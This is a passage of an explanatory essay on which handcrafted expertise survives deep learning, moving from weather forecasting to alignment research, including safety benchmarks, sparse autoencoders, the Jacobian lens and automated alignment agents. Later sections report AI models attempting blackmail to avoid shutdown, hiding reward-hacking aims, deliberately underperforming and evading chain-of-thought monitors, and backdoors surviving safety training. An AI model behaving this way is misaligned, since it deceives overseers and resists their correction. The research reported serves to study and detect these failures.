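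This explains the missing records, but not why the physics-based model was more accurate on record days. In the example, the network's squared error on a record day is 4² = 16. A physics run that gave 42 or 37 at random, with the right chances, would average 0.8 × 5² = 20, a larger error. So the physics-based model either captured something that the networks missed or benefited from the way the researchers scored the forecasts. Scoring may well have contributed, since Van Velthoven and colleagues found that changing only the data used as the truth could reverse the ranking of single forecasts for 2020.

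Comparing ensembles is fairer because both sides then forecast probabilities. Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles for heat on land in 2022, using two Google networks, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (a version of GenCast). They also included the IFS ensemble after a standard statistical correction that many weather services apply before issuing a forecast. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

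| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records, 3 days ahead | Records that occurred, per record forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS | 39–45% | – | 1.48 |
| IFS, corrected | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | about 0.97 |

The raw physics-based ensemble gave no warning of about two in five records. A simple correction fixed most of these misses but made the ensemble forecast too many records. Both networks forecast roughly the right number and scored better, and weather station readings confirmed the overall result.

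Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles, also on data from 2022. The networks beat the IFS ensemble on heat and cold records at almost every forecast range, and their lead on heat grew with the margin over the old record. Their lead on wind shrank at larger margins and longer ranges. One year is a short test, but the claim that networks fail on unprecedented heat now looks weak. There is much stronger evidence that they underestimate cyclone intensity.

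### What the networks still take from physics

Learned weather forecasting is now more accurate than physics-based forecasting for most purposes, but it still depends on physics-based models. According to ECMWF's *Building shared foundations for machine-learned weather prediction*, the learned systems in operation still use conventional data assimilation, so a physics-based model helps produce the starting point of each forecast.

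Such a model also helped to produce the training data. For the second version of the AIFS ensemble, ECMWF pretrained the network on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2022, then trained it further on more recent analyses. The US weather agency NOAA now also runs learned models. Jacobs reports in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* that Daryl Kleist, a manager at the agency, attributes much of their gain in skill to training on analyses.

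A network can outperform the model that made its training data because a reanalysis combines that model's forecasts with observations. The observations repeatedly correct the forecasts towards the actual weather, so the network can learn from those corrections as well as from the physics.

The dependence can cause faults that are hard to anticipate. ECMWF (2026) describes a fault its staff called "rain pox", in which the AIFS predicted blobs of rain far from any real weather system. An update to the physics-based model had changed the soil moisture values that the AIFS received. The network had wrongly learned that wet soil leads to rain, so the new values caused it to predict the false rain. ECMWF corrected the inputs and retrained the network to give soil moisture less weight. Expertise in meteorology was still useful after the network had taken over the forecast, because somebody had to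 recognize that the rain was physically implausible and find its cause.

Developers are trying to reduce the dependence. WeatherNext 3 takes in raw satellite images every hour, though it still starts from an ECMWF analysis. *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model* presents Laxmi, a network that learned rainfall from satellite estimates instead of reanalysis. Measured against the same kind of satellite data, its one-day forecasts had about 20% less error than those of either the AIFS or the IFS. Physics-based training data can therefore limit a network's accuracy where the physics-based model is poor.

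The most radical attempt is AI-DOP, a network trained only on observations. It forecasts directly from the latest 30 hours of them and uses neither an analysis nor a reanalysis. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) reports that a prototype now runs in real time. The prototype uses only some of the available observations. If AI-DOP eventually matches the AIFS, data assimilation will lose its main role in forecasting, and deep learning will have replaced the last large handcrafted step.

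### Which causes pass the test

Weather forecasting can show that a cause was not enough by itself to make expertise last, but not that it contributed nothing. Knowledge of the physics clearly was not enough, because once decades of reanalysis existed, a network could learn the behaviour of the atmosphere without anyone programming in the equations. A single state on GraphCast's grid covers about a million places, and ERA5 contains tens of thousands of such states. Even an event without precedent in one region may resemble something in another. GraphCast and the AIFS forecast the 2024 floods in Dubai up to eight days ahead, although the rainfall was about twice the regional maximum in the training data. Messori and colleagues cite research that attributes the successful forecasts to similar storms in other regions.

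A narrower explanation might still hold, that handcrafted methods last when their formulas are nearly exact and quick to compute. The equations for air are known, but no computer can solve them for every cloud and gust, so the forecasting program is an approximation with typical errors that a network can learn to correct. The formula for projecting a point onto a photograph is nearly exact and takes almost no computation, which could be why bundle adjustment still leads in precision. However, it is easy to find a distinction between two cases after seeing how they turned out, and the only other case that clearly fits is robot control, where the models of friction and motors are approximate.

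Scarce data protected handcrafted methods only until someone found a substitute for real data. Boosted trees lost their lead after developers learned to generate artificial tables, and handcrafted controllers for walking robots lost ground to policies trained in simulators. Robots that handle objects still have no good substitute for real-world data.

The first two causes also work against each other. An accurate model can generate training data, as simulators do for robots, so the knowledge that protects a method at first can later be used to train its replacement. Reanalysis is a milder example because it also needs real observations. If this reasoning is right, handcrafted methods should last longest in domains with scarce data and no good model, although they may not be very good there.

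Cost and speed have protected only methods that are cheap to run, such as boosted trees and classical planners. Physics-based forecasting needs a supercomputer. NOAA's main learned model uses 0.3% of the computing that the agency's physics-based model needs for a 16-day forecast, according to Jacobs, so in this field the cost argument favoured the network. (The figure leaves out training.)

In weather forecasting, the risk of rare failures delayed the removal of the old method more than the adoption of the new one. ECMWF and NOAA added learned forecasts and kept the physics-based ones running. Forecasters can compare the two before they issue a storm warning, whereas a robot's motors can follow only one command at a time. The risk of severe failures may therefore protect handcrafted methods more in control than in forecasting, but none of the cases tests this directly.

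Weak comparisons explain some of the apparent resistance to deep learning. For example, neural networks seemed worse at forecasting record heat until researchers compared ensembles with ensembles. Early comparisons on tabular data erred in the other direction by favoring neural networks, so claims that handcrafted methods still win need as much scrutiny as claims that they have lost.

The need to check answers looks like the strongest reason handcrafted methods lasted, although weather forecasting is a poor test of this. A forecast can be checked only after the event, and nobody expects a proof that it will be right. Deep learning displaced handcrafted methods in forecasting, which fits the explanation but does not confirm it. SAT solving and software verification provide better evidence, because neural networks have taken over other work there but not the checking.

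That protection does not extend to the people who write the answers. The work on seL4's theorems showed that an unreliable author is safe to use when a reliable checker tests the result, so checking probably sped up the automation of proof writing.

### Four roles for the older methods

Handcrafted methods still used alongside neural networks mostly do one of four jobs, though some do more than one. COLMAP, for example, refines the camera positions that networks estimate and has also produced training data for those networks.

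| Role | Examples | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser behind a network | Bundle adjustment, position estimates in camera tracking | Networks that are precise enough by themselves |
| Source of training data | ERA5, robot simulators, COLMAP | Learning directly from raw observations |
| Fallback | Boosted trees for very fast answers, the IFS for fine detail | Cheaper computing, networks with finer detail |
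| Checker | Kernels, SAT proof checkers, geometric tests of loop closures | Users who no longer need certainty |

The optimiser takes a network's rough answer and makes it consistent with measurements or known equations. Physics-based weather models can do something similar. Messori and colleagues describe a Canadian system that steers a physics-based model towards GraphCast's large-scale pattern and leaves the fine detail to the physics. For the July 2023 floods in northern China, researchers used a learned global forecast to drive a regional physics-based model, which extended useful forecasts of the heaviest rain from 3 days ahead to 8.5. Among the studies in the review, hybrids gave some of the largest and most consistent gains. But handcrafted methods keep this role only while the network's output lacks precision or detail, and in 3D reconstruction that gap narrowed considerably in a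 single year.

Expertise in a handcrafted method can stay valuable long after deep learning has overtaken the method on accuracy, if the method still supplies training data. But supplying data takes far fewer people than using the method everywhere would, because one reanalysis or simulator can serve many developers. AI-DOP and VGGT-Ω's use of unlabelled videos are early attempts to do without such data.

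The IFS is useful as a fallback only if ECMWF maintains it. ECMWF still improves it, partly because the AIFS starts its forecasts from IFS analyses. If neural networks could forecast directly from observations, ECMWF would have to justify the IFS's supercomputer time by the fine detail and the few kinds of extreme that the IFS still forecasts better.

The checker's role is the most secure of the four, but it may also employ the fewest people. A small team can write a kernel that checks any number of proofs. Most of the remaining human work is on what the kernel cannot check, especially the specification.

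## What researchers have argued about which alignment knowledge will last

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend, and to find out whether they do. People in the field have worried since before ChatGPT that the next advance in AI would make their knowledge obsolete. They disagree about how to choose work that will last. Some look for general principles, others for problems that larger models will still have, and others for methods that improve with more computation.

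### The worry about a change of paradigm

One writer compared safety research in 2018 with street cleaning in the 1890s. New York then had more than a hundred thousand working horses, and better ways of removing their dung would have looked like a sound investment. Cars and electric trams soon removed the problem and brought new ones, such as exhaust fumes. Safety research on existing AI could likewise go to waste if the problems it addresses disappeared, or if they remained but needed different solutions. Runaway horses and cars both hit pedestrians, for example, but stop lights and airbags look nothing like the methods used to control the horses.

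The writer expected most of machine learning's basic assumptions to be obsolete within decades, including that systems are trained with gradients and that they are trained before they are deployed. The writer argued that specifying rewards for reinforcement learning agents, then a central safety problem, would matter only if several of those assumptions held.

Within a few years, language models provided a partial test of which alignment knowledge would last. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, leading researchers were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever understand human values. Models trained on text then learned a great deal about those values, so explaining to a machine what people care about became a smaller problem, but getting it to act accordingly was still a problem.

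But gradient-based training survived, and so did reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an important safety technique. In RLHF, people compare a system's outputs, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the system learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *What just happened?* recounts that researchers first used RLHF on agents in toy environments and then on language models. OpenAI's evaluators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

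The paradigm therefore changed sooner than the 2018 writer predicted, but less deeply. RLHF may have lasted partly because it improved products. *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers advanced AI capabilities so much that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning. Safety knowledge with no commercial use may not carry over as easily.

A later reply to this kind of worry is that alignment work on language models could help even if the most dangerous future systems are not language models. Researchers could reuse some of the behavioural tests, and well-aligned language models could help train and supervise the new systems.

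### Principles that carry over

Another response is to look for principles general enough to still hold after the next change. The model for this is Emmy Noether's 1918 theorem that every symmetry in the laws of physics implies a conserved quantity. For example, momentum is conserved because the laws are the same everywhere. Her proof covered only classical physics, but the principle also held in quantum mechanics and helped physicists narrow the search for its laws.

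The researcher who drew this lesson for alignment cited Chris Olah's team as a warning. The team had studied the inner workings of image networks and then, in this account, had to start almost from scratch on the transformers behind language models. A commenter disagreed, pointing out that the team had made fast progress on transformers. It had also carried over the idea of circuits, small groups of connected units that perform a recognisable task, and the expectation that similar circuits appear in different networks.

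Both accounts can be right. Finding a circuit that detects curves in photographs doesn't help explain a text model, but knowing how to look for circuits may save years of work. Nobody has compared Olah's team with an equally able one that had never studied image networks, so the team's speed isn't enough to determine how much knowledge carried over.

The advice is weakest on how to recognise a durable principle. Its author suggests mostly trusting instinct, with simplicity and generality as rough guides. But Sutton told researchers to stop building in simple ideas about space and objects, among other things.

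### Which safety scores rise with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace such instincts with measurements of which safety scores improve anyway as models become more capable.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. They put the scores on a common scale and combined them into one capability score per model, giving more weight to the tests that best separated the models. This capability score is the first principal component, which captured 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

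The measure of agreement, Spearman's correlation, is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4 on safety. The differences are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite ones give −1.

These are some of the results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer:

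| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests in disguise | −0.31 |
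| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so the safety benchmarks at the top of the table were hardly distinct from capability tests. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

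The choice of metric could matter as much as the topic. The Brier score rewards both accuracy and calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. On one knowledge test, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration alone had a correlation of only 0.20.

### The advice to leave some problems to scale

In a companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) argue from these results that safety problems that shrink as models improve will lose importance, so safety researchers should leave those to others and work on problems that scale does not fix. They add that if AI starts to automate AI research, safety research may get only a small share of the computing power and should not spend it on making models more intelligent.

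The advice follows only if the benchmark measures the safety property. QuALITY, for example, tests whether a model understands a long text. Its high correlation with general capabilities could mean that larger models will solve the problem of supervising AI, or that the benchmark is a poor measure of supervision. Ren and colleagues accept that such benchmarks fail to isolate safety, so the benchmarks are poor evidence for leaving the problem alone.

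In a comment on the post, shash42 also objected that more capable models are usually newer, so developers may have applied more safety research to them. A high correlation might then partly reflect work that the advice tells people to stop doing. adamk agreed that the correlations do not establish causation and might not persist, but defended them as a starting point.

nostalgebraist noted that correlation ignores the size of an improvement. If safety scores rose only from 50 to 51 between the weakest and strongest models, the correlation could still be 1. A problem like that would be almost as bad in the best models as in the worst.

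### What newer models show

The 2024 post predicted that more capable models might start to be less sycophantic, just as they had become more truthful. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) offers modest support. In Google's Gemini 2.5, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic on average than the smaller Flash model (1.94 compared with 1.71, where higher is worse). In Gemini 3.0, Pro was slightly less sycophantic than Flash (1.46 compared with 1.53). Both sizes improved between versions, so a change in training may explain more than size does.

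Other safety properties still show no strong link with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily models choose dangerous actions and found a correlation of about 0.10 between general quality and safety. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared capability with two kinds of safe behaviour:

| Behaviour | 21 models from 2024–25 | Expanded set of 40 or 41 |
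|---|---|---|
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 | −0.16 |
| Refusing harmful requests despite jailbreaks | 0.08 | 0.34 |

Both correlations shifted towards more capable models being safer, but the uncertainty is large enough that both shifts could be noise. Models from different developers also differed in safety when their capability scores were similar. This suggests that developers' choices affect safety, though the study cannot establish the cause.

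Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, asks how much work it takes to fix a problem as models grow. If N is a model's size, the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target is

B(N) = a · N^α

If the safety budget grows in proportion to N, the work becomes easier to afford when α is below 1 and harder when α is above 1. Canale estimated α mostly on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using a plan fixed in advance. The last column of the table shows what each estimate implies for a model 100 times larger:

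| Problem | α | Effort compared with the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | 0.8 times |
| Risky stated preferences | 0.48 | 9 times |
| Attacks on text classifiers | 0.60 | 16 times |
| Sycophancy | 0.89, too uncertain to classify | 60 times |

Researchers could easily remove a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a trigger, when they knew the trigger. But the backdoor survived general safety training at four of five model sizes.

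These are small experiments by one author, who makes no claim about the most advanced models. For some problems, α approached 1 among the larger models. But the framework shows why an average over all safety problems can mislead. If one problem initially takes 100 units of effort and has α = 0.5, and another takes 1 unit and has α = 1.2, the second takes more effort than the first once models are about 720 times larger.

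### Methods that improve with computation

In 2025, *The Sweet Lesson* drew a different conclusion from Sutton's essay, arguing that AI safety solutions should improve with more computation. One of its examples is debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge and a longer argument should make dishonesty harder to hide. Another is interpretability research that explains the most important parts of a network first and continues as far as the computing budget allows.

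More computation helps only if the method moves towards a safe result. *The Sweet Lesson* argues that theory should establish what a method would do with unlimited resources, and that experiments should check whether the theory's assumptions hold in practice. A commenter gave RLHF as a cautionary example. As training continues, the reward model's score keeps rising, but the quality it is supposed to measure eventually falls. A larger reward model reduces this gap.

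In 2026, Anthropic described a direct way to use computation for alignment work. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 propose a fix for one alignment failure, train a model for about 30 minutes, measure the result on safety benchmarks and try again. Anthropic considers this comparatively safe to automate because success is measured on an objective benchmark.

That relies heavily on the benchmark. Wang and colleagues found that always answering "unsafe" scored 0.690 on R-Judge, a test of recognising dangerous behaviour by AI agents. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe behaviour to some extent. An automated search for a higher R-Judge score could therefore settle on a useless rule, much as SATLUTION's agents learned to stop early and guess.

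### Can detailed understanding keep up?

Another argument from 2025 applies Sutton's thesis to alignment. On this view, alignment researchers rely too much on human ingenuity when they hope to understand an AI system's plans in detail and adjust its incentives. As AI agents gain freedom, they choose more of their own intermediate goals. The agents that copy themselves most effectively become the most common, so natural selection eventually overrides their designers' intentions.

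The bitter lesson alone is not enough to support this conclusion. Sutton's examples show which methods worked best at tasks such as chess, not whether people can understand a finished system. The effect of natural selection also depends on what determines which systems get copied. As long as companies decide that, they can favour obedient systems, much as breeders favoured tame dogs. The argument would be stronger if agents copied themselves without permission.

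*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* starts from a similar premise, that the fastest route to powerful AI will probably reveal little about how the systems work, but reaches a different conclusion. It treats a science of artificial minds as necessary for aligning systems smarter than people, so a lack of understanding is a reason for pessimism rather than for giving up on understanding. The interpretability methods in *The Sweet Lesson* suggest a way to address this problem, because understanding might also improve with more computation. Whether it can improve as fast as the systems grow is an open question.

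### Choosing a problem and choosing a method

adamk and colleagues seek problems that scale leaves alone, while *The Sweet Lesson* seeks methods that scale improves. The two sound contradictory, but they refer to different uses of computation. One is the ordinary training that makes models more capable, and the other is computation spent on a safety method.

Suppose that making models 100 times larger cuts false answers from 10% to 2% without special effort but leaves sycophantic answers at 10%. adamk and colleagues would work on sycophancy. A handwritten filter might cut the sycophancy rate to 6%, however much computation is available. A training method might start at 10% but halve the rate with every tenfold increase in the computation spent on it, reaching 2.5% after a hundredfold increase. *The Sweet Lesson* would favour the training method.

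If every developer adopted that method and spent more on it as models grew, sycophancy would start to fall with scale. Ren and colleagues count this as success. They recommend judging safety techniques partly by whether they make safety improve with scale. Once a technique does this, they argue, researchers can move to other problems. Knowing how to find such methods would then stay useful longer than expertise in any one failure.

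The two approaches can still lead to different conclusions about problems that scale reduces too slowly. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), which presents its graphs as intuitions rather than data, argues that alignment improves as models become more capable, but not fast enough to keep up with the higher stakes. If failures became half as common while each did three times as much damage, total harm would rise by 50%. A problem can therefore become less common as models become more capable and still need dedicated work. The essay calls for ways to turn more computation into honesty, monitoring and obedience to users' intentions, and predicts that this will take many rounds of experiment rather than one clever idea.

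## How kinds of alignment work compare with the durable domains

Alignment researchers prove theorems about systems, examine the insides of networks, train and test models, and argue about what could go wrong. These activities are too different for a single comparison with SAT solving or 3D reconstruction to fit them all. Each can instead be assessed for four traits that may have made expertise last elsewhere: an exact model of the problem, answers that are easy to check, too little data to train a replacement, and rare but serious failures.

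| Kind of work | Exact model | Cheap checking | Scarce data | Costly rare failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal guarantees | For narrow systems | Of the proof, not of its assumptions | Not the main limit | Yes |
| Interpretability | Of the network's arithmetic, not its concepts | Partly, with planted flaws | Few real cases of deception | Yes |
| Training and evaluation | No | Where a good benchmark exists | Only for rare or new failures | Yes |
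| Conceptual work | Rarely | No | Yes | Yes |

Rare failures could be very costly in all four, so this trait cannot explain why one kind of expertise might outlast another.

### Formal guarantees and the drug pump

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes giving AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

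Suppose a neural network controls a pump that gives a patient a drug every hour. The specification is that the drug level must never exceed 5 units. In the world model, the body removes between 10% and 30% of the drug each hour, and a valve limits each dose to 0.5 units. If the level is at most 5 now, it will be at most 0.9 × 5 + 0.5 = 5 an hour later, so it can never rise above 5. The verifier does not need to analyze the network, because the argument holds for every dose that the valve allows.

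The world model in this example is deliberately cautious. Nobody has to know a patient's exact removal rate, as long as it falls within the range. But a patient with failing kidneys might remove only 2% of the drug an hour. At the maximum dose, the level would then climb towards 0.5 / 0.02 = 25 units, even though the proof contained no mistake. The specification could also be wrong, for example if a second drug made 3 units dangerous.

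Critics may object that nobody can specify harm, or model the world, well enough for a general-purpose AI. A system that writes emails and code affects the world through other people's decisions, which the world model would have to predict. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* answers part of this objection by requiring the model to cover only effects relevant to the specification. That is a good answer for the pump, where the specification concerns one number. It helps much less if the specification is "do not harm people", because almost any effect could be relevant.

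A simple inequality shows how much the world model matters:

P(violation) ≤ P(violation, if the world model is right) + P(the world model is wrong)

If the verifier limits the first term to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model omits something important, the total limit is still about 1%, and a stronger proof would barely change it. The proposal lets the verifier use several world models, which accounts for some of this uncertainty, but only for possibilities that somebody thought to include.

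The verified microkernel seL4 is an encouraging but imperfect precedent. People wrote its code and could explain what each part was for, whereas nobody wrote the billions of weights in a large network. Its specification concerned memory and permissions, which have exact definitions, and its environment was mainly a processor with documented behaviour. The proof also does not cover whether the programs running on the kernel cause harm.

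seL4 is therefore a better precedent for verifying the software around an AI system, such as the software that confines it to one computer, than for verifying the AI itself. That narrower task has an exact model and cheap proof checking, like the rest of software verification. Expertise in it will probably last for the same reasons, even if language models write most of the proofs.

### How sparse autoencoders look for concepts

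Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is computing. A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and a single number often responds to several unrelated concepts. One hypothesis is that each concept has its own direction, a particular pattern across all the numbers. The model can then represent many more concepts than it has numbers, as long as only a few are active at once.

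A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to recover these directions. It approximates a list of activations x as a sum of learned directions dⱼ, each with a strength zⱼ that is usually zero:

x ≈ Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ

Training minimises

‖x − Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many directions at once.

Suppose there are only two activations, and the autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can reconstruct the activations (3, 4) exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, with a total strength of 7. It can also reconstruct them exactly as 5 times the third direction, and the penalty is smaller because the total strength is only 5. If the model had combined the first two concepts, the autoencoder would reconstruct the activations perfectly but identify the wrong concepts.

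Researchers usually cannot detect this kind of mistake, because they have no list of the model's true concepts. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes on a practical task, recognising prompts with harmful intent. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights learned from labelled examples.

The researchers used 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 for a harder test, which drew on different sources and included unfamiliar jailbreaks. The linear probes were nearly perfect even on the harder test. A probe using a single autoencoder direction could not fit even the training prompts. With about 20 directions, it did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on the new ones. Linear probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activations, so the autoencoder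 had lost relevant information.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (ICML 2025) reports similar results. Sparse autoencoders sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods gave no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers recall that promising early results kept disappearing once they found a strong baseline. Much the same happened with the first neural networks for tabular data.

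The probes had an advantage in these tests because a probe learns from labels that specify what to look for. An autoencoder may be more useful to someone who does not yet know what to look for. Smith and colleagues found it helpful for noticing accidental formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts. They still gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, although they had invested a lot of work in it.

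### Random directions that score almost as well

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations. They generated each activation, a list of 100 numbers, from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. All four designs accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%.

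Almost all the directions they found were among the most common. This is a serious weakness for safety work, where the concept that matters might be one the model rarely uses, such as a plan to deceive.

The researchers then trained autoencoders on real language models but held parts of them at or near random values. If the standard scores measure whether an autoencoder has found real concepts, these versions should do much worse:

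| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Ease of interpretation | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising concepts from a few directions | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The scores clearly cannot prove that an autoencoder has found a model's concepts, though it may still have found some. In one version, each direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept at right angles to the starting point, so training had room to learn something real.

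### Reading words a model has not written

Interpretability research also produced a more encouraging result in 2026. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words that the model is disposed to write, now or later. For each layer l of the network, they calculated how small changes in its activations hₗ affect the activations in the final layer:

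Jₗ = average of ∂h_final / ∂hₗ

The average covers later positions in the text and a thousand prompts, so it reflects the model's general tendencies rather than one sentence. Multiplying an activation by Jₗ and then by the matrix the model normally uses to choose its next word gives a score for every word in its vocabulary.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the lens ranked "Soccer" highly just before the model named it. They then replaced the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, and the model answered "Rugby". In a broader test, they split each concept's representation into a part that the lens could read and a remainder. Swapping the readable part put the new concept among the model's five likeliest answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5% of trials, although the remainder contained about 93% of the variation.

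That comparison matters because partly random autoencoders had also done well at changing a model's answers. The low score for the remainder makes it less likely that any large enough change would have had the same effect.

Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to look for misbehaviour. In one fictional scenario, a model learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage", but also "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for words like "fake" and "fictional", the model called the scenario a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. It still refused in most runs, so recognising the test was not the only reason it behaved well.

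Other researchers had trained a model to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this aim. The lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" even on unrelated questions, such as a multiplication problem. Neither word appeared for a model without the hidden aim, and an older technique, the logit lens, did not find them in the model that had it.

Planting a flaw and then looking for it makes checking much easier, but the researchers already knew which words to count. An auditor looking for an unknown flaw would have to recognise the important words among many harmless ones. The lens can read only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised kind of misbehaviour might not pass through the part of the model that the lens can read.

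Interpretability researchers have an exact description of the network, down to every weight and operation, but it does not show them what the network is planning. Their expertise may be closer to knowing how to run good experiments than to geometry. Sparse autoencoders lost much of their appeal within about two years, while the habit of testing against simple baselines helped researchers judge both them and the lens.

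### When a model's reasoning becomes harder to read

Many evaluation methods depend on recent models writing out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can read this text, called the chain of thought, or have another model search it for signs of misbehaviour. According to Gizmodo, a 2025 paper whose co-authors included several OpenAI researchers described such monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

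OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that its newest model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The model had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. Most of the evidence came from tests in which the model was told to evade its monitors, so it concerns the model's ability to do so more than its inclination. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that developers need auditing methods that do not rely on the chain of thought.

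The same overview reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the new model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous one. Some of this improvement is probably real. But if the flagging system relied on the written reasoning, it may also have missed more misbehaviour. A decline in the readability of the reasoning therefore makes it harder to tell whether other safety methods are working.

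A change in model design could make the problem worse. Fortune (2026) reports that the model uses a looped transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation before it writes anything. The safety experts in the article worried less about this model than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard to keep reasoning readable.

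Expertise in reading chains of thought could lose its value because a company wants a more efficient model. Bundle adjustment doesn't face this risk, because the same geometry applies to new cameras.

Evaluation can also fail without any change of design. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model can solve only by attacking something outside the permitted targets. Each new test makes a known failure easier to find, but the serious failures may be ones that nobody has thought to test for.

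### The automated researchers and the 28 people

Where good benchmarks exist, AI agents can already do much of the work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describe the experiment in which Claude agents at Anthropic repeatedly proposed training methods and tested them. The agents worked on ten failures, one at a time:

- sycophancy, hallucination and concealing uncertainty
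- deception, power seeking and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how people measure success
- compliance with jailbreaks, and with instructions hidden in the data a model reads
- social bias and violations of privacy

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. They trained small open models and measured them on three to five benchmarks. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

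(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

For example, if training raised a model's rate of honest answers from 60% to 90%, the method closed 0.3 / 0.4 = 75% of the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean across benchmarks, which favored methods that worked on all of them. Results of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 average 0.57, but their geometric mean is 0.4, and a method that brings no improvement on one benchmark scores zero overall. The evaluators also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities.

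For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the research team then implemented. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for people.

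Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not see their results and try again. The agents could, and their score was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had random errors of about 2 points, the highest score would typically be about 5 points too high. An error of that size cannot explain the result on deception, but the agents' chance to learn from failures might explain much of it. The researchers also note that people at leading laboratories, with more time and resources, might have produced better ideas.

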